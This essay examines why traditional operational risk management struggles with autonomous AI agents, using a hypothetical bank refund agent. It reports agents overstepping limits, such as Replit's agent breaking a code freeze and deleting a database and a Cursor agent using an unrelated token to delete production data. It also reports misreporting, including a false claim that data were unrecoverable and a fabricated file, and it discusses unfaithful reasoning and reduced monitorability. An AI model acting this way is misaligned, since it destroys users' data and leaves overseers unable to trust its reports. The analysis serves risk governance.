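# Why traditional operational risk management struggles with autonomous AI

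## What is operational risk management, and what does it assume?

Operational risk management is how organisations guard against losses from their everyday work, such as a payment that goes out twice, a clerk who steals, a system that crashes or a flood in the server room. The usual definition comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body in which central banks and bank supervisors agree common standards. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, which sets how much capital a bank must hold against such losses (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets), defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, such as the risk of fines and settlements, but excludes damage to reputation and strategic risk, such as a poor decision to enter a new market.

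The same standard sorts losses into seven types of event: internal fraud, external fraud, employment practices and workplace safety, dealings with clients and products, damage to physical assets, business disruption and system failures, and failed transaction processing. These types already cover some software problems, since the standard's examples include "model errors" and "model / system misoperation". That may be one reason why most banks, according to Deloitte's report *CTRL + Operational Risk*, are fitting AI risks into their existing operational risk categories instead of creating a new one.

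The practices have spread far beyond banks. The encyclopedia article *Operational risk* traces the definition in Solvency II, the European Union's directive for insurers, to earlier Basel rules. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) announced the latest version of its scheme for dividing up risk work as a model for all organisations, whatever their size or complexity. The trustees of the University of North Carolina at Greensboro keep a copy of the IIA paper among their documents.

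### The cycle

Operational risk management runs in a cycle. To illustrate the steps, suppose a retail bank has a refunds desk, where clerks decide whether to refund customers who complain about a fee or a failed payment.

The cycle starts with a risk and control self-assessment, a periodic exercise (often yearly) in which a business unit lists its risks, scores them and judges the controls on each. The manager of the refunds desk might list a refund to the wrong account, a refund paid twice, a clerk who pays a friend, and an eligible customer turned away. The manager then scores each risk on how likely it is and how much it would cost. The firm uses these scores to decide how much protection is worth paying for. Where the harm is small, it can accept a higher failure rate and fewer controls.

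A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a failure. The IIA's position paper on the three lines model defines controls more broadly, as any action to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its goals. Preventive controls act before a loss, for example by having the payment screen reject any refund above the clerk's limit. Detective controls find a loss that has already happened, for example by comparing refunds with complaints each night to find any payment without a matching complaint. Corrective controls limit or undo the damage, for example by recovering the money and fixing the form that misled the clerk.

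Operational risk management relies heavily on two preventive controls. Segregation of duties means that no one person or system may both start and approve a consequential action. On the refunds desk, a clerk proposes a large refund and a supervisor releases it, so one dishonest or careless person cannot issue a bad refund alone. Change control means that nobody alters a process or system until someone else has reviewed, tested and approved the change, with a way to reverse it if it goes badly. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) updated principles dating from 2003 in areas including change management.

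Between assessments, managers watch key risk indicators, numbers that tend to change before losses occur. For the refunds desk, these might be the backlog of open cases, the refunds per clerk, or the share of refusals that customers appeal. Each indicator has a threshold, and when it is crossed, managers report it to someone more senior. The desk also keeps an audit trail, a record that lets someone later reconstruct who did what and on what authority.

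When something goes wrong, the desk records what happened, when, what it cost and how much of the money was recovered. In banking, this record can directly affect how much capital a bank must hold. The Basel Committee asks for ten years of loss data, or at least five from a bank that is new to the method, and multiplies the average annual loss by 15. The bank must hold more capital if the result is above a benchmark that grows with the bank's size, and less if it is below. In the committee's worked example, a bank with a size measure of €35 billion has a benchmark of €5.37 billion. Dividing by 15 gives about €358 million, the average annual loss above which the bank's capital requirement rises. National supervisors may switch off this part of the formula, and by default it does not apply to the smallest banks. The reason for using past losses is that the last ten years are thought to be a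 decent guide to future losses.

The last step is to test whether the controls work as described. A tester checks a sample, say 25 of the quarter's large refunds, rather than every refund. If all 25 have the supervisor's approval, the tester concludes that the approval step works. That conclusion is more reliable when the sample is large and the refunds are similar. Findings from the tests and the loss records go into the next self-assessment.

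### Three lines, and a separate discipline for models

The three lines model divides this work among three groups. Management is the first line, so the people who run the refunds desk also own its risks. The second line, usually a risk or compliance function, brings expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of whether the whole arrangement is adequate. Independence distinguishes audit from the other two lines. According to the IIA, the second line is never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting lines, and auditors should decline to give assurance on any activity for which they have recently been responsible.

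Banks also practise model risk management, a related discipline in which they validate, monitor and govern quantitative models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, published revised guidance with two other agencies in April 2026. The OCC's edition, *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet sums and software that only follows fixed rules. The Federal Reserve's edition, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers model development and use, validation, monitoring, governance and products from outside vendors.

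Model risk management focuses on the model, while operational risk management starts from the work around it. Suppose the refunds desk uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that a claim is fraudulent. A model risk manager wants to know whether the estimate is sound and whether people use it only for its intended purpose. An operational risk manager asks what happens to the desk and its customers when a bad score goes through, who would notice, and what it would cost.

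In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) name three pillars of model risk management, which they take from the 2011 guidance that the April 2026 text replaced. The first is effective challenge, which means review by people with the competence to find flaws, the incentive to look for them and the influence to bring about changes. The second is validation that goes deeper when more is at stake. The third is continuous monitoring, because conditions drift away from the data used to build the model. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve staff writing in a personal capacity, think model risk management should cover AI agents. The US agencies left agents out of the new guidance, so banks must turn to their broader risk-management practices, including operational risk management, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes.

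### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats until it judges the task done. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives the fullest description of the parts. At the centre is a large language model, which takes in instructions as text and produces text in reply. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcome of each action back in as new input. Further software, the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools and services, and sometimes to a memory. In the report, "plans" means that an agent produces output people would associate with planning if a person had produced it, and doesn't imply understanding or intent.

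A fixed program differs from an agent even when it does the same job. A refund script might pay out whenever the same fee appears twice within a day and pass everything else to a clerk. Somebody wrote each branch, and the same input gives the same result every time. Its errors are therefore repeatable, and Deloitte points out that bugs of this kind are comparatively easy to diagnose and fix. An agent has instructions and tools but no complete set of branches, so it chooses each step based on the result of the last one.

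Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines and rule-based automation also have loops. Systems built on language models differ in their generality, because the same model can read a complaint, search an account, interpret a policy and draft a letter.

An agent also differs from a model that only advises. The fraud model on the refunds desk produces a score, and a clerk decides whether to act on it. If the score is wrong, the clerk has a chance to notice before any money moves. An agent that gets the same case wrong may have already paid the refund by the time anyone notices.

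People's chance to intervene depends on the agent's autonomy, the degree to which it decides on and carries out actions without human approval. Autonomy is distinct from ability and is partly a design choice. An engineer can add a checkpoint to the harness so that even a very capable model needs a clerk's approval for every payment, or can leave the checkpoint out.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified. It arises from training, long operation or interaction, and examining the parts separately does not reveal it. Deloitte describes a similar risk, unexpected capabilities or actions that nobody programmed or intended, and lists it among the AI risks that do not map directly onto the standard categories of operational risk.

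### The refund agent

Suppose a bank hands its refunds desk to an AI agent. The agent reads customer records, grants or refuses refunds of up to £200 without needing anyone's approval, and writes to customers with the outcome. It handles 10,000 cases a day, or about one every nine seconds around the clock. If it granted every refund at the limit, it would pay out £2 million a day.

In an easy case, a customer might write that the bank has charged her a £35 fee twice. The agent decides to check her account, calls a tool that retrieves transactions, and finds two identical charges four minutes apart. It then looks for an earlier refund, finds none, pays her £35 and sends a short apology. A muddled complaint about three accounts and a deceased mother's standing order could take twenty steps that nobody laid out beforehand.

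The refund agent is a roughly realistic example, though it runs a little ahead of common practice. Goodwin's law firm note *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the regulator supports a "measured approach" to bringing agentic AI into banks' core operations and customer service. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in insurance, financial services and online retail, they found customer-facing agents in use, but under tight constraints. These agents follow a handbook of procedures, base their answers on retrieved documents, and decline to answer when they find no source. The refund agent also follows a handbook, but it moves money as well.

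On paper, the agent fits into the existing arrangements fairly easily. The £200 limit is a preventive control, the log of its actions is an audit trail, and a new version of the language model goes through change control. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes roles for the three lines as well. The first line is responsible for the agent, its authority and what happens to customers. The second line sets the risk policy, challenges the metrics and oversees containment. Internal audit, the third line, checks the design and effectiveness of the controls. The board and senior managers remain accountable throughout.

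### Five assumptions

Reid and colleagues agree that much of how organizations manage people carries over to AI agents, including narrow permissions, separated duties and audit trails. They look for new kinds of failure where an agent replaces a person and an assumption behind an established practice no longer holds. Five such assumptions matter here. They are inferred from what the steps of the cycle need in order to work, and neither the Basel Committee nor the IIA sets them out as a list.

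1. People can list the possible actions in advance. A self-assessment covers the risks that somebody thought to write down, and a preventive control blocks an action that somebody foresaw. Bank supervisors do have a technique for cases where the list runs out, reverse stress testing, which Nagaraj and Lee describe as starting from the failure of the institution and working backward to the conditions that would cause it. The ordinary self-assessment runs forward, from the list.

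2. Behaviour stays stable between reviews. A yearly assessment and a quarterly sample tell the manager about all the other days only if the desk goes on working as it did. Change control supports this by making each alteration an event that someone has to approve. The ten-year loss record stretches the idea over a decade, although the Basel Committee does add that loss data are most relevant when they have a clear link to the bank's current business and technology.

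3. People can intervene in time. Indicators, alerts and escalation procedures all end with a person who has to do something. They limit a loss if that person arrives while it is still small, or while the bank can still reverse it.

4. Records reveal reasons. Someone who reads the file afterwards can work out why a thing happened as well as what happened. Even the filing of losses depends on this. A clerk who sends £150 to the wrong account through a typing slip has caused a processing loss, and a clerk who sends it there because the account is a friend's has committed internal fraud. The two payment records could be identical.

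5. Failures are largely separate. One clerk's mistake does not make the clerk at the next desk likelier to make the same one, so errors stay small beside the total, a tester can generalise from a sample, and a second approver has a fair chance of catching what the first one missed. The opposite is a common-cause failure, in which many units fail at once from one shared flaw. Nagaraj and Lee find the same premise at the scale of the whole financial system, whose stability rests on one institution's trouble being mostly its own, so that the others can absorb the shock.

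## How can an agent stay within its permissions and still act wrongly?

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for £150, and a fraud investigator has left a note on her account asking colleagues to hold all payments until Friday. The agent pays her on Wednesday, when a clerk who had read the note would have waited. The agent uses its own login, the amount is under its £200 limit, and every access check passes.

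Computer systems usually handle a request in three stages. Authentication establishes who is making the request, often by checking a password or a token (a string of characters that works like a key). Authorisation determines whether that party may take this type of action. Execution is the action itself, such as sending a payment. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) identifies a gap between authorisation and execution, using refunds as an example. An access control can confirm that an agent may issue refunds up to a certain amount, but not whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval, whether the customer has consented, or whether the firm has suspended refunds for the season.

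An agent can stay within its permissions and still act wrongly because a bank grants permission in advance for a type of action, but whether a particular action is right depends on facts that turn up later. This rarely causes trouble with human staff. A clerk with a £200 payment limit understands that the manager expects them to use it sensibly, not to pay £200 to whoever asks, but an access list cannot record that expectation.

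In September 2026, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard belonging to Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, and gave the buyer his pickup address. According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, Robb had set the agent's permission to "Always" but thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta replied that the agent had not breached its privacy controls, and promised a clearer prompt. The agent could have complied with those controls and still accepted an offer that Robb expected to review first.

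An agent can stay entirely within its authorisation yet go against the expectations of the person or firm it acts for. Kaul and colleagues call this a behavioural governance failure. They also give a formula, in which an action α is a failure when R_S(α) = Valid and α ∉ I_O. R_S is the access check on the system that carries out the action, and I_O is the set of actions the agent's owner wants. They apply the formula to attackers who manipulate an agent, but it describes an honest mistake equally well. A computer can work out R_S from a list of permissions, but nobody has a full list for I_O, most of which exists only as what sensible people at the bank would say if asked. Kaul and colleagues want owners to write more of it down as rules, which separate software would check before each action. They accept that the checks can only be as good as the rules, and they had no test results to report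 when they published.

Reid and colleagues describe a related problem, the specification-execution gap, which is the difference between what people meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while working. They class it as a risk factor, a condition that makes failures more likely, and expect it wherever an agent's behaviour depends on reasoning that nobody can fully specify at the design stage. Suppose the refund agent follows a handbook rule to refund any charge for which the customer had no warning. The bank meant a warning by any route, but the agent searches only the customer's emails, finds none and pays, although the bank had sent a letter. The agent's permissions were correct, so a better access list would not have prevented the mistake.

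An agent can act within its permissions and still violate a plain instruction. 24 Kanal's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* describes a developer who told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The agent completed ten of its eleven tasks without trouble. The last was to rebuild a test folder containing 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. While clearing out the test folder, the agent followed the links and, in less than two minutes, deleted about 55,550 files, only some 7,300 of which were meant to be deleted. It is debatable whether the agent misread the instruction or the disk, but it had permission to delete files, and a person would have understood what the developer meant.

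### Four controls on the refunds desk

An agent can get around the £200 limit by splitting a payment. If the bank owes a customer £300 and the payment tool rejects a request for the full amount, the agent can pay her £150 twice. Each payment is valid, but the supervisor who should have approved a £300 refund never hears of it. People have long split invoices to stay under a signing limit, and capping the total for each complaint as well as each payment works fairly well in both cases. But someone has to choose what the cap applies to. A cap per complaint misses a customer who complains twice, and a cap per customer misses a married couple with a joint account. A clerk who exploits such a gap risks losing the job, but Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent.

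For larger refunds, the bank might add a second agent to approve what the first one proposes. If both agents run on the same language model, this provides little of the independent checking that segregation of duties is meant to ensure. Whatever misleads the first agent in a badly worded complaint will probably mislead the second too, because both learned to interpret text from the same training.

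Some evidence suggests that such shared blind spots are common. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two of the models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Running the checker on another company's model would therefore not make it fully independent, and two copies of the same model would presumably agree even more often. The figure doesn't transfer directly to refunds, because two wrong models will sometimes agree by chance when a question has only a few possible answers.

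Barrak studied an arrangement closer to the refunds desk, in which one agent wrote a plan, another carried it out and a third criticised the work. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. This may be partly because developers train language models to be agreeable. Weng and colleagues found that a range of leading models tend to conform to answers other agents have already given. A checker that reads the complaint before seeing the proposed refund should therefore do better than one that starts from the proposer's reasoning.

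Mixing models helps less than one might hope. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

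The desk's written procedures have a different weakness, in that they depend on readers to fill in what they leave out. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel. The chatbot passes the request on accurately to a booking agent, but the request doesn't include a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues suggest a form with required fields, so that the booking can't proceed until someone fills them in. This works for any fact the form's designer thought to ask about.

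A manager might write in the refunds handbook, "refund duplicate fees promptly and apologise". A human clerk following that instruction would still not send a cheerful template to a man writing about his dead mother's account, and she would pause at a customer's fourth "duplicate" in a month. The manager left these things out because no previous reader had needed them.

Finally, change control begins only when somebody changes the system. Suppose a consumer website publishes a template for complaint letters, and within a week a third of the bank's complaints follow it. The agent happens to treat some of the template's phrases as strong evidence, so it starts granting refunds that it would have refused a month ago. Because the model, instructions and tools have not changed, there is no new version to review, and the agent's decisions shift without anyone's approval.

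When someone does make a change, a successful test may be a poor guide to how the agent will handle later inputs. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried an agent called OpenClaw on a test email account, where it worked correctly. 24 Kanal reports that when she moved it to her main inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her commands to stop. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) attributes the failure to an inbox bigger than the agent could handle. A reviewer who had only the test results would probably have approved the move.

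### The confused deputy

An agent can also act wrongly because another party leads it to misuse its legitimate authority. Such an agent is called a confused deputy. The other party could not take the action directly, so it gets the deputy to take it. This happens to people too, as when a caller persuades a receptionist to unlock a door.

Suppose the bank has a second agent that sorts incoming complaints and cannot make payments. It forwards a case with a note that the refund has been approved, although nobody approved it, and the refund agent pays. The payment system shows a valid action by an agent permitted to take it. Reid and colleagues think agents built on language models are especially prone to this error, because developers generally do not train the models to question the authority behind an instruction. They recommend giving each agent in a chain only the permissions its task needs.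 They also recommend checking again at every sensitive action that the responsible person approved it, so that an agent never treats another agent's output as proof of approval.

These checks are useful where approvals are recorded, since the refund agent can look up whether a supervisor signed. They help less when a customer misleads the agent, because customers are entitled to write in and the agent has to read their letters to do its job. A letter can be false even when the sender's identity and the agent's permissions are in order. Kaul and colleagues have this kind of adversary in mind, one who works entirely through an agent that already has access instead of trying to break in. Their framework inspects the agent's resulting action but does not prevent the manipulation.

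Banks are also becoming less certain about who is acting in a customer's account. US banks have detected AI agents inside customers' accounts, and many of the agents appeared to have valid login details from the customers themselves, according to a reporter cited by Blaze Media. A bank can then confirm that the login is genuine but learns little about who is choosing the transactions.

### Two deleted databases

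The best-known case of an agent misusing access it had been given comes from software development. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was nine days into building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no changes. According to SaaStr's own account, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

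The agent still had direct access to the live database. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database for previews, testing and production (the version with real data that customers rely on). The SaaStr team had not realised this. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

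Replit's agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked, according to his post in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback covers database changes, according to The Stack. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

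When Lemkin asked the agent for an explanation, its reply, quoted by Tom's Hardware, was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that was wrong about whether a backup would work could easily be wrong about its own workings too. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he wrote that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

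Fortune (2025) described the agent's changes as unauthorised. Lemkin had forbidden them, but the agent's technical permissions allowed them, so the database accepted its commands. Lemkin had given the freeze only as an instruction in conversation, and no software enforced it. On 20 July he complained publicly that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service, and by his account the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

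A similar loss hit PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a post on Bubbles, the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine job in a test environment. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting production data, without asking for confirmation. The backups were in the same volume.

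Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. The firm later recovered its data. TechYes advises some caution in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database* (2026), because part of the story comes from the agent's own account. PocketOS is also a less clear-cut example than Replit. The agent stayed within what the token allowed, but the firm had issued the token for another purpose and had not known that it allowed so much.

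Nobody knows how common such cases are. Mint reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had listed 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the tasks that went well.

### Would narrower permissions be enough?

One could reply that both firms gave an agent too much access. Freedom of the Press Foundation blames the PocketOS loss partly on the decision to let an agent reach production code at all. Brinsa (2026) objects to the word "rogue" in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* because it does not explain how the agent got the power to do harm.

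The reply is largely right about these two cases. Replit responded by separating the development and production databases and keeping the agent out of production by default, and SaaStr accepts that this would have prevented its loss. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the loss at PocketOS. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *AI Security Priorities*, a panel of more than 20 experts and officials also ranked finer-grained permissions for agents third in importance among the field's needs. One of the contributors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, a conflict of interest disclosed in the report.

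Narrower permissions do make some work harder, as Replit's customers quickly noticed, though the inconvenience seems small compared with a deleted database. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one customer found the separation of the two databases annoying during rapid development and asked for the old arrangement back. Others suggested workarounds, including pointing the live app at the development database, which would undo the protection. In another thread, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who had worked with databases since 1989 could not find a way to make a routine change to a live table. Some of these difficulties were temporary, because Replit later automated such changes, as Thom describes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*.

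Restricting permissions is a worse trade for the refund agent than for an agent that builds apps. The app-building agent almost never needs to wipe a production database, so a firm can remove that permission and lose little. The refund agent's right and wrong payments are the same type of action, so removing that permission would stop both. David Sacks, a technology investor, has suggested read-only access as a sensible interim step for customers' agents in bank accounts, but a refund agent with read-only access cannot pay refunds. If the bank cuts the limit from £200 to £50, the most the agent can pay out in a day falls from £2 million to £500,000. But the agent can still pay a £35 refund that it should have refused, and a customer with a sound claim for £60 now has to wait for a clerk. A payment limit also cannot stop the agent from refusing someone who deserves a refund, because a refusal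 moves no money.

The bank could add conditions instead of lowering the limit. It might let the agent pay only when the same fee appears twice within a day, on an account with no investigator's note and no earlier refund. Each condition blocks some bad payments but also some good ones. Reid and colleagues see the same trade-off among firms that use customer-facing agents, where narrowing an agent's scope makes it easier to control but less able to solve problems. With enough conditions, the refund agent does little more than the fixed script that paid out on duplicate fees, and a clerk again has to handle the muddled complaint about three accounts and a standing order.

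## What can an audit trail show, and what does it leave out?

When a customer disputes one of the refund agent's decisions, the access check doesn't help because it passes good and bad payments alike, so the bank has to turn to the audit trail. An investigator wants the trail to show what the agent did, which agent acted and on whose authority, what information the agent had, and why it decided as it did.

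Suppose a customer complains about three £40 overdraft fees, one each in March, April and May, and writes that nobody warned her about them. The agent refunds the March fee and refuses the other two, and she appeals. The log of her case might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Case opened, with the full text of the complaint |
| 09:14:03 | Agent R-03 starts, with the versions of its model, instructions and handbook |
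| 09:14:05 | Transaction search finds £40 fees on 3 March, 3 April and 5 May |
| 09:14:06 | Account note: "fourth complaint this year" |
| 09:14:07 | Message search finds one warning, sent on 30 March |
| 09:14:09 | Written reasoning: "Customer had a warning before the April and May fees. Refund March only." |
| 09:14:10 | Payment of £40 passes the access check (limit £200, set by the head of refunds) |
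| 09:14:11 | Letter goes to the customer |

The log shows that £40 went out, not £80. It also identifies the copy of the agent that acted and the manager who set its limit. It covers the information the agent had fairly well, because the bank stored what each search returned. A thinner log might contain only "read account notes", and someone may have edited those notes by the time of the appeal.

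The reason for the decision is harder to establish. The agent's written reasoning fits the handbook but doesn't mention the note about earlier complaints. The note may have made no difference, or the agent might have refunded all three fees if the note hadn't been there. The log would look the same in both cases. In the second case, though, the agent is penalising people for complaining, and a clearer rule about warnings would not stop it.

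Some disputes can be settled without knowing why the agent acted as it did. A clerk can reopen the case, read the same records and decide afresh whether the customer should get her other £80. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on AI in retail finance, calls for roughly this much information. It says that a firm's customers and its regulator should both be able to find out what an agent did, who had authorised it and how things turned out (quoted by the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). The agent's reason matters more when the bank wants to know how the agent will treat the next customer.

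### The agent's written reasons

Many language models generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reed and colleagues warn that this text, though it reads like an explanation, has "no necessary connection with the truth". An agent's account can be wrong even about plain facts, as the false report about backups in the Replit case showed.

Researchers can test whether written reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what drove the answer. They add a hint to a question, pick out the answers the hint influenced, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The account note in the refund case is a hint in this sense.

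Early results with this kind of test were mildly encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing, mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did. Later in 2025, however, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned the cues only 39% of the time.

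*Lie to Me* (2026) compared that figure with the 74.8% it found for DeepSeek-R1 in a similar test. It gives three likely reasons for the gap: its hints were more explicit, it counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A bank therefore can't apply either percentage to its own logs as a general rate. Even at the higher rate, the reasoning left out the influence for about a quarter of the influenced answers.

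Newer models are not necessarily easier to monitor. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can work out what a model did, and what influenced it, from the evidence the model leaves. OpenAI tested it by having a second model read Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, and then answer questions about Astra's behaviour.

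OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative reasoning. Astra sometimes wrote almost no reasoning, and when it wrote more, most of the gap with Sol closed. In two of the test settings, OpenAI introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change. This is the same problem as the unmentioned account note, though nobody had asked the model to hide anything.

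OpenAI also tested how well Astra could control its reasoning when told to. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to answer a trivia question without reasoning about it. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. In chains of thought of about a thousand tokens (short pieces of text), Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

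Written reasoning is still useful evidence despite these results. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed to complete a task, so a long and difficult case should leave more evidence than a quick refusal. Observers who saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with Sol. In one of the two settings where Astra's reasoning hid the influence, its final answers mentioned it more often than Sol's did. A bank should therefore keep both the letter to the customer and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, so reasoning that is harder to read does not by itself mean worse behaviour.

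In their Gradient Institute report, Reid and colleagues still regard reasoning traces as one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. That seems right as long as investigators treat a trace as a lead to check, but it may change. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear other companies will copy and extend Astra's "looped" design, eventually producing models whose reasoning steps people cannot read at all.

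### Running the case again

An investigator who doesn't trust the written reason can test it. The bank could rerun the overdraft case without the note about earlier complaints and see whether the agent refunds all three fees.

A rerun may come out differently even with the note left in. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly by chance. A different word early on can lead to a different search and then a different decision. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each step of a twenty-step case. The chance that it repeats all twenty choices is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, though some of the other paths would end in the same decision.

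Developers can turn this randomness down. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, an October 2026 paper on tracing agents' errors, set it to zero in its experiments but still averaged its results over three runs, which suggests that the runs could still differ.

By the time of the appeal, the bank may also have revised the handbook, and the customer's account will have new transactions. If the bank rents the model from another company, that company may have updated it. *Lie to Me* could not rule out such an update to DeepSeek-R1, even though the study was meant to compare like with like. A useful rerun therefore needs the original data and the exact versions of everything, which is a good reason to log them at the start of each case.

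A bank can measure how often each outcome occurs, even though Reed and colleagues are right that a generative model's precise response is "unpredictable and irreproducible". It might run the case 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. If the agent refunds all three fees in 5 runs with the note and 40 without it, the note almost certainly affects the outcome.

A few reruns would not be enough. If the agent refuses the two fees in only 30% of runs, three reruns would all contradict the original decision about a third of the time (0.7³ is 34%), and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the log was faulty. Even the larger experiment shows only what the agent tends to do. It cannot prove what caused the original decision, and it tests only the influences that someone already suspects.

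### Several agents, one refund

The investigation gets harder if the bank divides the work among several agents. Suppose an intake agent summarises the customer's full letter, the refund agent makes a decision using the summary and the handbook, and a checking agent reviews that decision but sees only the proposed payment. Even if each agent's log is complete, no single log contains everything that went into the decision.

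Reid and colleagues describe three ways an investigator can fail to find the agent responsible. The records may have gaps. They may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to pick out. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. The evidence can also lie in a sequence of entries. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of a $4,800 transfer, which looks normal alone but may be part of a fraud if it is one of five to the same destination. An investigator who opens only the disputed entry would miss the pattern.

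Finding the agent is also not enough if nobody can connect it to a person. Reid and colleagues point to agents that share a login and agents that serve several people without recording whose task they are doing. Making the connection can also take time. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, indicates that OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably behind the attack.

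*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a language model can do the investigator's job. Its dataset, Who&When, covers 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. The tasks were research questions with known answers. For each failure, human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

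The researchers then had language models look for the error by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. On the one hand-designed system, the best score for naming the right step was 8.77%.

The three experts also found it hard, spending 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their judgements. If customers disputed 1% of the refund agent's cases, or 100 a day, tracing them at that pace would take about 46 hours of expert work each day. Refund logs might be quicker to read than these, but the bank would still need several people working on disputes almost full-time.

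Part of the trouble was that Who&When recorded only what each agent wrote, and not what it had been reading when it wrote it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures from three systems, with the inputs, tool calls and settings included, and tested what happened when they took information away:

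| What the investigating model had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |
| Full record, but not the task's correct answer | 59% | 26% |

Fuller records clearly help, and a bank that logs only its agents' messages loses useful evidence. But even with the full records, the investigating model missed the decisive step about 70% of the time. These results suggest that Reid and colleagues are too optimistic in treating hard-to-find steps as a matter of better record-keeping.

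The last row of the table is probably closest to a bank's position. *Error-Propagation Modeling* notes that real investigations often lack the correct answer that a benchmark supplies, and in a disputed refund the two sides disagree about the correct answer.

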